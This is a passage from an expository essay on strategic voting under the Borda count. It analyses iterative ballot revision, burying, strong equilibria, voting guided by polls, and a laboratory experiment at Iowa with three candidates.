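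Then 24 voters, eight for each leader, take turns electing their favourites. Each must lower both rival leaders by at least a point. With the favourite kept in first place, this means giving second place to E or Z, and every one of the 24 chooses Z. Each move gives Z three points, and every three moves cost each leader two. The leaders stay close to one another throughout, so there is always a voter with a reason to move, while Z climbs from 3 points to 75. (With four candidates, some voters must put both fillers above the rival leaders for the numbers to work out.)

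Z is now one point behind. The first of its two supporters moves Z back to first place and Q to last, and Z wins. The voter who ranks E, P, Q, R, Z can't elect E, P or Q, but can elect R by moving it to first place, which produces a tie that R wins. Z's second supporter then puts Z first and R last, which puts Z seven points ahead of P and further ahead of everyone else. No voter who prefers another candidate can overcome that lead, so the process stops.

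Z wins even though 31 of the 33 voters truthfully rank it last and it loses to every rival by 31 to 2 on the truthful ballots. On those ballots, the winner has an average position of 2.27 and Z has 4.76. Their scores are 90 and 8, a ratio of 11.25. In every election of the family, Z gets 2(m−1) truthful points from its two supporters and each leader gets at least n(m−1)/2, so each leader's truthful score is at least n/4 times Z's.

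The voters in this example choose their filler badly. Given the others' ballots, E would have served each of the 24 just as well as Z, and all of them prefer E. *Impact of Tie-Breaking on the Manipulability of Elections* (Bailey and Tovey, 2024) studies minimally dishonest voters, who never submit a ballot if a more truthful one would get them an equally good result. Such a voter would use E whenever that is safe, because moving E from fourth place to second reverses two pairs of candidates, while moving Z from fifth to second reverses three. If the 24 had followed this rule, the first 15 burying moves would have given Z no points. E would then have been one point behind the leaders, too close to use as a filler, but even if the last nine voters had all used Z, Z would have reached only 30 points. The example also needs an exact three-way tie at the start and the right order of moves. It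 proves that best responses can lead to a terrible Borda winner, but it doesn't suggest that such winners are common.

### How much the ratio exaggerates

The dynamic price of anarchy depends on how many points a rule gives for last place. Bailey and Tovey illustrate this with "plurality+", which gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for any other place. It always elects the plurality winner, but its price of anarchy can never exceed 2, because with n voters every candidate gets between n and 2n points. They therefore recommend rescaling every rule so that scores run from 1 to m.

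For the Borda count, the rescaled score is Borda's original score, which gives 1 point for last place and m for first, divided by the number of voters. In the 33-voter election, the totals become 123 for R and 41 for Z, so the ratio falls from 11.25 to 3. The ratio can't exceed m, however many people vote.

The corresponding election with 309 voters and five candidates has a ratio of about 106 on the usual scale, more than nine times the ratio with 33 voters. But the winner's loss in average position grows only from 2.48 places to 2.72. The ratio grows without limit because Z's score stays at 8 while the leaders' scores keep rising.

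The gap between the two rules remains after rescaling. In large elections of this family, the rescaled ratio ends up at (m+1)/2 or more for the Borda count and approaches 1 for plurality.

Part of plurality's advantage comes from judging its winners by first places. Kavner and Xia kept plurality as the voting rule but let each voter's utility depend on the winner's place in that voter's ranking. If the utilities are Borda points, the worst-case loss is at least (m−2)(n/m − 2) points, so it too grows in proportion to the electorate. Their construction for three candidates looks like this with 14 voters:

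| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | A, C, B |
| 5 | B, A, C |
| 1 | C, A, B |
| 3 | C, B, A |

A and B have five first places each, and A wins the tie-break. C's supporters then switch to whichever of the two they prefer. More of them prefer B, so B wins by 7 votes to 6. B has as many truthful first places as A, so there is no loss in plurality score. But A's truthful Borda score is 16 and B's is 13. In larger versions of this election, the loss approaches a third of a place in average position.

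Even so, plurality can't elect anyone like Z under these rules of play, because its final winner always has at least n/m − 1 sincere first places. This guarantee depends on voters starting with truthful ballots and changing them one at a time. Bailey and Tovey show that other equilibria can lack it. Suppose three voters rank A, B, C, two rank C, A, B, and B loses all ties. If the first three all vote for B, B wins by 3 votes to 2. If one of them switched back to A, B and C would tie and C, their last choice, would win. So B wins with no sincere first places, even though all the voters are minimally dishonest. Iterative voting never reaches this outcome, because on truthful ballots A wins by 3 to 2 and nobody can gain by changing their vote.

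### Simulations with cautious voters

Grandi and colleagues studied more typical elections. They generated 10,000 profiles under impartial culture, each with five candidates and a Condorcet winner, and varied the number of voters from 20 to 100. Voters could use only restricted moves: M1, M2, or those of 2-pragmatists and 3-pragmatists. Each turn went to the voter who had most often wanted to move without getting a turn.

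Condorcet efficiency rose under plurality with all four kinds of move. It also rose under instant runoff, to more than 95% with M2. The Borda count was the exception to the general improvement, but Grandi and colleagues don't quantify the change.

Grandi and colleagues also compared the winner's average position on the truthful ballots before and after revision. Under plurality, it improved clearly with M2 and with both kinds of pragmatist, but only slightly with M1. They say it gets worse under the Borda count, where the winner starts with the best possible average position and so can't improve. They left Borda out of the test for that reason, so the size of the loss is unknown.

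Their figures for M2 do put a limit on how often the winner can have changed. These come from 10,000 profiles with 50 voters:

| Rule | Profiles in which anyone moved | Average moves in those profiles | Most moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2,902 | 11.8 | 27 |
| 2-approval (one point for each voter's top two) | 2,395 | 9.1 | 17 |
| Borda count | 1,961 | 8.1 | 31 |
| Instant runoff | 1,173 | 1.7 | 7 |

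In about 80% of the Borda elections nobody had an M2 move to make, so the truthful winner stayed in office.

A small election shows how cautious moves can make the Borda count worse by both standards. Ties are alphabetical.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | G, F, H |
| 1 | G, H, F |
| 1 | F, H, G |
| 1 | H, F, G |

G is the first choice of three of the five voters and wins the Borda count with 6 points to F's 5 and H's 4. Under M2, the voter who ranks H first can lift F to the top, which ties F with G on 6 points and elects F. G's supporters already rank G first, so they cannot respond. F therefore replaces G, the Condorcet winner, and the winner's average position worsens from 1.8 to 2.0.

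If G's supporters could bury F, one of them would submit G, H, F. G would then win by 6 points to 5, and nobody could change the result. In the five-voter election, too, the Condorcet winner wins only because one of A's supporters buries B, which none of the four restricted moves allows. Burying may help Condorcet winners more generally, because a majority prefers the Condorcet winner to any candidate who has displaced it, so more voters have a motive to bury that candidate than to protect them. The simulations can't test this because they leave burying out.

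For the same reason, they can't produce a disaster like Z's victory. M2 never lifts a candidate out of last place, so Z would never get more than 8 points in the 33-voter election. A Borda winner there needs at least 66, the mean score. Loreggia proves a related guarantee for M1 and M2 in *Iterative Voting, Control and Sentiment Analysis*. A candidate can't be the final winner if every voter prefers the truthful winner to that candidate and a tie between the two would go to the truthful winner.

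### More candidates and similar voters

Impartial culture makes close elections common, which gives voters more chances to change their ballots. Grandi and colleagues therefore ran a second set of simulations with an urn model, which makes voters' preferences more alike. The second voter has a 10% chance of copying the first at the middle setting and a 50% chance at the highest. One version had 500 voters and five candidates, like a political election. The other had ten voters and 25 candidates, like a Doodle poll to schedule a meeting.

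With correlation at 10%, Condorcet efficiency again rose for the other rules but not for the Borda count. The improvements were larger in the Doodle version and very small with 500 voters. Revision was generally rarer when voters were more similar, except under the Borda count. Truthful Borda scores improved only slightly under the other rules, and Grandi and colleagues again did not test the Borda count on this measure.

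When Loreggia drew votes from real rankings of films, skaters and kinds of sushi, a voter changed their ballot in only about 5 to 10 of every 10,000 profiles, because many of the rankings were nearly unanimous. These results are weak evidence about political elections, where voters disagree more, but they show that revision can be rarer than it is under impartial culture.

*Learning agents for iterative voting* simulates voters who use reinforcement learning to adjust their strategies, with rewards that depend on who wins. They learn to make decisions about as good as those of well-known voting procedures. The elections use plurality, however, so we can't tell from the results whether Borda voters would learn to bury rivals or to avoid the fillers that make burying dangerous.

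### Average gains under plurality

Kavner and Xia proved that plurality's worst case is atypical under impartial culture. For any fixed number of candidates, revision raises the expected total utility that voters get from the winner by an amount of constant order, even if they move in the least helpful sequence. The proof sorts elections by how many candidates are close enough to win with one more vote.

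If only one candidate can win, no voter changes their ballot. If two can, supporters of the other candidates switch one at a time to whichever of the two they prefer, until one side has no voters left to switch. The two leaders start at most one vote apart, so the one who wins the head-to-head comparison wins the election. Under impartial culture, that candidate tends to give the voters more utility. With n voters, a two-way near-tie has a probability of order 1/√n and produces an average gain of order √n, so the expected gain from these near-ties stays roughly constant as n grows. Near-ties among three or more candidates are so much rarer that any expected losses from them become negligible in large electorates.

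With Borda points as utilities, a constant total gain shared among n voters improves the winner's average position by on the order of 1/n of a place, which is very small when n is large.

Whether revision raises or lowers welfare also depends on the voters. *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* examines three-candidate elections in which most voters hold one of the two rankings from the five-voter election, A, B, C or B, C, A, with equal probability. C's supporters, who make up less than a third of the electorate on average, are equally likely to hold C, A, B or C, B, A. With an even number of voters, revision increases expected welfare if C's expected share is above a fifth and reduces it if the share is lower. With an odd number, revision always increases expected welfare. The paper describes other experiments on the welfare effects of iterative voting, with both simulated and human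 voters, as inconclusive.

Neither proof carries over to the Borda count. Under plurality, candidates who are out of contention stay out, so the final winner must be one of those who were nearly tied at the start. Both proofs rely on this, but under the Borda count Z began 82 points behind and still won. The proofs also assume that the process stops, which may never happen here.

For rules that can cycle, Kavner and Xia suggest averaging welfare over the cycle, but leave the calculation to future work. The calculation is easy for the two-voter election that never settles (A, B, C, D against C, D, B, A). Each of the four candidates wins once per cycle, and their truthful scores average 3 points, compared with 4 for the truthful winner, C. With two voters, this one-point difference means that the winner's average position over the cycle is half a place worse than C's.

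Under impartial culture, the expected loss in the winner's average position shrinks towards zero as a Borda electorate grows. A voter can make the first move only if the two leading scores are within m − 2 points of each other. The typical gap between them grows like √n, so the chance of such a close result shrinks like 1/√n. Even then, the winner's average position can worsen by at most m − 1 places, whatever voters do after the first move and even if they never stop. Kavner and Xia measure the total loss across voters, which could still grow while the loss per voter shrinks.

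Bailey and Tovey draw a different lesson from the rarity of such close results. They think it is too restrictive to call an election safe whenever no single voter can change it, since voters in large elections may still act strategically. The average-case argument shows that voters revising their ballots one at a time are a minor threat to a large Borda election, but it doesn't show this for a committee, where the leading scores are often close.

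### Whether truthful score measures quality

Brânzei and colleagues call their use of truthful scores perhaps the most debatable part of their model. They argue that the score is the best available substitute for a candidate's quality when voters report only rankings. They leave as an open question the alternative of assuming that voters have hidden utilities and comparing the winners' total utility.

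If all utilities are independent draws from the same uniform distribution, the welfare argument for average position shows that the truthful Borda winner has the highest expected total utility that any method based on rankings can achieve. Iterative voting is such a method as long as the order of moves doesn't depend on how strongly voters feel, because voters in the model move whenever this produces a winner they prefer, however slightly. Under these assumptions, repeated revision can't raise expected utility and may lower it. Lehtinen finds benefits from strategic voting in a different model, where voters weigh the size of a gain against the risk of a worse result.

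Actual utilities may differ greatly from these averages. In the earlier version of the five-voter election where A's total utility is twice B's, the single burying move doubles total utility, even though it lowers the winner's truthful score. A majoritarian would approve of the move whatever the utilities, because it elects the Condorcet winner. The dynamic price of anarchy of 7/6 represents a loss only to someone who judges candidates by average position.

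The result of the 33-voter election is harder to defend, because Z has the worst average position and loses every head-to-head comparison by 31 votes to 2. Z could have the highest total utility only if its two supporters had more at stake than the other 31 voters combined.

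## Organised majorities and elections guided by polls

In a large electorate, voters who revise their ballots one at a time almost never get a chance to change the winner. A group acting together can still change it, and so can many voters reacting at once to a poll. In a Borda election, these two kinds of coordination don't always favour the same candidate.

### What a majority can do

Any group with more than half the voters can elect any candidate x, provided it knows how everyone else is voting:

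1. Pair each outsider with a different member of the group. Since the group is larger, at least one member is left over.
2. Each paired member reverses the outsider's ballot, moves x to the top and submits the result.
3. Each leftover member ranks x first and the other candidates in any order.

A ballot and its exact reverse together give every candidate m − 1 points. Moving x to the top of the reversed ballot cannot lower x's total or raise a rival's, so each pair gives x at least m − 1 points and every rival at most m − 1. Each leftover member ranks x first, which gives x another m − 1 points and each rival at most m − 2, so x wins outright.

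In the five-voter election (three ballots A, B, C and two B, C, A), this method has two of A's supporters move B to last place while the third votes honestly, which elects A. The same three voters could even elect C this way if two of them voted C, A, B and the third also ranked C first.

If there is a Condorcet winner but another candidate is winning, a majority prefers the Condorcet winner to that candidate and can elect it by changing their ballots together. So no other candidate's victory is stable against joint changes of ballots, but this doesn't show that the Condorcet winner's own victory is.

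### When a stable result exists

A strong equilibrium is a profile of ballots at which no group of voters can change their ballots together and elect someone whom every member of the group prefers to the current winner. Sertel and Sanver (2004), in *Strong equilibrium outcomes of voting games are the generalized Condorcet winners*, introduce the idea with a story about Rowland Hill's pupils at his father's school, who elected a committee by standing beside the boy they liked best. Some pupils then moved away from boys who had more supporters than they needed, or no hope of winning, to help other boys.

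Under plurality with an odd number of voters, the candidates who can win at a strong equilibrium are exactly the Condorcet winners. If everyone votes for the Condorcet winner, the voters who prefer any given rival are a minority and can't elect that rival. Sertel and Sanver find it ironic that plurality often fails to elect the Condorcet winner when people vote honestly, but always elects it at a strong equilibrium.

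The Borda count gives minorities more power. Suppose everyone ranks x first and y second, and then k voters switch to ballots with y first and x last. The remaining n − k voters each give x a one-point lead over y, while the k voters each give y a lead of m − 1. So y overtakes x when k is greater than n/m, which is only a third of the voters with three candidates. For an odd number of voters, Sertel and Sanver's theorems therefore leave a gap:

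- Only a Condorcet winner can win at a strong equilibrium.
- A candidate is certain to have a strong equilibrium if, for each rival, fewer than about n/m voters prefer that rival.

(With an even number, a candidate who ties some head-to-head comparisons and loses none may also win at one.)

Some elections in the gap have a Condorcet winner but no strong equilibrium. Suppose there are nine voters and three candidates, with five voters ranking A first and four ranking A last. A's supporters can give A at most 10 points and must give B and C at least 5 between them, so either B or C gets at least 3. If the other four voters put that candidate first and A last, that candidate gets at least 11 points and beats A. A therefore cannot win in a strong equilibrium, and by the majority argument neither can B or C.

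A's supporters protect A best by spreading the lower places evenly over its rivals. Each rival then averages (m−2)/2 points from each of them, and the most the other voters can do is put one rival first and A last on all their ballots. If a share p of a large electorate supports A, then A survives when

$$p(m-1) > p\,\frac{m-2}{2} + (1-p)(m-1), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{2(m-1)}{3m-2}$$

So the share of voters that can be sure of electing its favourite depends on how well organised it is and what it knows:

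| Candidates | Voting honestly | Organised, but committing first | Organised, knowing the other ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 64.3% | 50% |

Each figure is a threshold that the share must exceed. In the five-voter election, 60% of the voters support A, but these three voters can't split their second places evenly between B and C, so whether a strong equilibrium exists depends on the tie-breaking rule. If ties go to A, the profile in which two of A's supporters bury B is a strong equilibrium. If A loses ties to both B and C, no strong equilibrium exists.

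Green-Armytage ran the same test on honest ballots in simulations and found the Borda count among the rules most vulnerable to groups of insincere voters.

Stability against single voters is a much weaker test. Bag, Sabourian and Winter (2005), in *Sequential Elimination vs. Instantaneous Voting*, prove that under a large class of rules, including the Borda count, a big enough electorate can be at a Nash equilibrium that elects someone other than the Condorcet winner. Two copies of the five-voter election are enough to produce such an equilibrium, because B leads A by 14 points to 12 and no single voter can close the gap, although six of the ten voters prefer A.

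The proposed remedy is to vote again after each elimination. In a Borda version, voters submit new ballots in every round and the candidate with the lowest score is eliminated. A majority can protect any candidate without knowing the other ballots, because ranking that candidate first puts its score above the mean. If the Condorcet winner is one of the last two candidates, it wins. With three left, a majority prefers the Condorcet winner to whoever would win without it, so that majority has reason to protect it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Baldwin's method follows the same steps but reuses the original ballots, so voters can't respond to an elimination. The proof assumes that voters look ahead through all the remaining rounds and that their choices depend only on which candidates remain, which is a demanding assumption with ten candidates.

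### Voting by the polls

Most voters in a large election don't belong to an organised group and know only what the polls tell them. Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, model how such voters behave. One ballot matters only if two candidates nearly tie for first place, and near-ties among three are so much rarer that voters ignore them. Let p<sub>ij</sub> be the probability, given a near-tie, that it is between candidates i and j. A ballot's chance of changing the result is proportional to the gap in points it puts between those two. A voter with utilities u therefore rates each candidate by

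$$R_i = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}\,(u_i - u_j)$$

and, under the Borda count, ranks the candidates from the highest rating to the lowest.

*Approval Voting*, a later account of the model, gives the example of a voter with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for three candidates. The voter thinks a near-tie would be between the first two with probability 0.7, the first and third with probability 0.2, and the second and third with probability 0.1. The candidates' ratings are then 5.5, −3 and −2.5, so the voter ranks the second choice below the third.

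In a voting equilibrium, voters cast the ballots that follow from their beliefs about near-ties for first, and the resulting totals justify those beliefs. If voters expect one candidate to trail another, they must think the trailing candidate much less likely to be in a near-tie for first. Myerson and Weber prove that an equilibrium always exists.

With three candidates, Borda voters can hardly ever treat the election as a contest between two. Myerson (1999), in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, explains that rational voters put a candidate with no chance in the middle of the ballot, because they gain more by using the top and bottom places to separate the serious contenders. Under plurality, the middle place earns nothing, so a candidate who falls behind loses even more support. This helps explain Duverger's law, the tendency of plurality elections to have two serious candidates.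 Under the Borda count, the middle place earns one point from each of the n voters. The two supposed contenders share the other 2n points, so the weaker of them has at most n. The candidate thought to have no chance therefore finishes ahead of the weaker contender, unless all three tie.

If we scale the five-voter election up to a large electorate, the model has only one outcome. Honest polls show A and B in front, so A's supporters start to bury B. If all of them did so, C would overtake B by 1.0 points per voter to 0.8. C would then be the main threat to A, and some of A's supporters would go back to ranking C last. The totals are consistent with the voters' beliefs when five sixths of A's supporters bury B. A then has 1.2 points per voter, and B and C have 0.9 each. A, the Condorcet winner, wins comfortably, but C ties with B even though every voter prefers B to C.

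### A divided majority

Myerson and Weber also studied an election like the one Borda used against plurality, in which a majority divides its votes between two similar candidates. *Approval Voting* gives the numbers. I'll call the candidates Orange, Green and Blue, as in the experiment described below:

| Share of voters | Utility of Orange | Utility of Green | Utility of Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
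| 30% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 30% | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Blue is a Condorcet loser, since 60% of the voters prefer each of the other candidates to it. The Borda scores depend on how many of those voters bury their second choice by putting Blue above it. Blue's supporters split their second places evenly between the other candidates.

| Majority voters who put Blue second | Orange, points per voter | Green | Blue |
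|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| One third | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

If Blue seems to have no chance, supporters of Orange and Green all have reason to bury each other's candidate, and Blue wins. But if Blue seems to be a threat, they have reason to vote honestly, and Blue falls behind. The equilibrium is between these cases, with all three candidates' expected totals equal. The majority voters are indifferent between their two possible ballots only if a near-tie between Orange and Green is 28 times as likely as one between Blue and either of them. In the model, these chances can differ this much even when the expected totals are equal.

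Plurality and approval voting each have equilibria in which the majority settles on Orange, and others in which it settles on Green. The Borda count has no equilibrium in which Orange or Green is the only likely winner. But plurality is the only one of the three rules with an equilibrium in which the majority stays divided and Blue wins clearly.

Blue's rise depends on rivalry within the majority. If Orange and Green were identical to every voter, nobody would gain by burying one to help the other, and Blue would trail by 0.8 to 1.1. *Comparison of Scoring Rules in Poisson Voting Games* covers the case of two candidates with the same position, using a different model of large elections. It finds that symmetric equilibria match majority rule only under scoring rules that strike a balance between rewarding a voter's best candidate and punishing the worst. According to Myerson, the Borda count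 is exactly balanced in this way.

The Borda count also does better under a different model of strategic voters. In *Scoring Rules and Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, Basteck assumes that voters repeatedly rule out ballots that can't serve them better than some other ballot. If all the voters agree that one of three candidates is the worst, the Borda count elects whichever of the other two the majority prefers. It is the only positional scoring rule that does this and also always elects a candidate whom everyone likes best. The result doesn't apply to Blue, because 40% of the voters rank Blue first.

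### The laboratory test

Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, tested these predictions at the University of Iowa. Their team included Myerson and Weber. Subjects voted in groups of 14, and the winner determined what each of them earned:

| Voters in the group | If Orange won | If Green won | If Blue won |
|---|---|---|---|
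| 4 | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| 4 | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| 6 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

Everyone knew the full table, but not who had which payoffs. Each group held eight elections in a row, so its members could learn from earlier results. The experimenters then reshuffled the subjects into new groups with relabelled candidates. They ran two sessions for each of the three voting rules, one without polls and one with a non-binding poll under the same rule before every election. The six sessions each had 28 subjects and 48 elections, for 288 elections in all.

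Honest ballots would elect Blue under plurality by 6 votes to 4 and 4. Under the Borda count they would give Orange and Green 15 points each and Blue 12, if Blue's supporters divided their second places evenly. Blue would draw level if two of the eight majority voters buried their second choice. (By my calculation, these payoffs keep them indifferent if a near-tie between Orange and Green is 7.75 times as likely as each of the others. The paper's probabilities imply 12.25, which doesn't fit its payoffs.)

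The table shows how often Blue, the Condorcet loser, won. A two-way tie counts as half a win and a three-way tie as a third.

| Rule | Without polls | With polls |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 26.0% | 19.8% |
| Approval voting | 19.1% | 14.6% |
| Borda count | 9.7% | 11.1% |

Blue never won a Borda election by more than one point, but the races were close, as the model predicts. In elections with polls, the candidates in first, second and third place averaged 37%, 33% and 30% of the points under the Borda count, and 51%, 39% and 10% of the votes under plurality.

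The majority voters buried their second choice on 19% of their Borda ballots without polls and 14% with them, less than the 25% needed for Blue to tie. About three quarters of their ballots were honest. They buried more often when Blue had trailed in the previous poll or election, which is the reaction the model depends on.

Polls helped the majority to coordinate under plurality. Orange or Green was ahead of the other in 44 polls, and the one ahead then won or tied for first in 41 of the elections. Two groups took turns electing Orange and Green. In the other four polls Orange and Green were tied, and Blue then won three of the elections and tied for first in the fourth.

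Borda polls were much less informative, because voters had reason to mislead one another. Blue's supporters wanted Blue to look weak so that the majority would keep burying, and more than two thirds of their poll responses were blank. More than half of the majority voters' responses were either blank or rankings that no belief about the race could justify as real votes. Of the 42 Borda polls with a single leader, only 18 had a leader who went on to win or tie for first. Blue led nine polls but won or tied for first in only one of the elections that followed.

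The evidence on Blue's victories is suggestive at best. Each combination of rule and polling had only one session. The difference between plurality and the other two rules had a p-value of 0.064, and the slight rise in Blue's Borda victories with polls could easily be chance. One ballot can also often decide the result in a group of 14, unlike in a large electorate.

### Where groups and polls disagree

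In the laboratory election, groups can settle on an outcome that polls would upset. Suppose everyone votes honestly and Blue's six supporters, who don't care whether Orange or Green wins, all put Orange second. Orange then has 18 points, and Green and Blue have 12 each. This is a strong equilibrium because neither Green's nor Blue's supporters can change the result in their favour. Green's four supporters can't raise Green above 12 points or bring Orange below 14. Blue's six supporters already give Blue the most points they can, and however they divide their second places, either Orange or Green will have at least 15.

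If a poll showed these totals, though, Blue's supporters would see Orange as the candidate to beat and put Green second instead. This couldn't elect Blue, but a voter who follows the polls acts on any small chance that the race will be closer than expected. Green would then be in the lead, so Orange's supporters would have a reason to bury Green, and each such reaction helps Blue.

In the five-voter election, by contrast, A's supporters all want the same winner. If they organise and know the other ballots, they can elect A, and in a large electorate with the same preferences the polls lead them to A as well. Organising and following polls can produce different results when a majority agrees on whom to keep out but not on whom to elect. The laboratory majority could have kept Blue out by voting honestly, without any information about the other ballots, because a candidate whom more than half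 the voters rank last can't win a Borda count. But each of its eight members could hope to gain 40 cents by burying the other camp's candidate.
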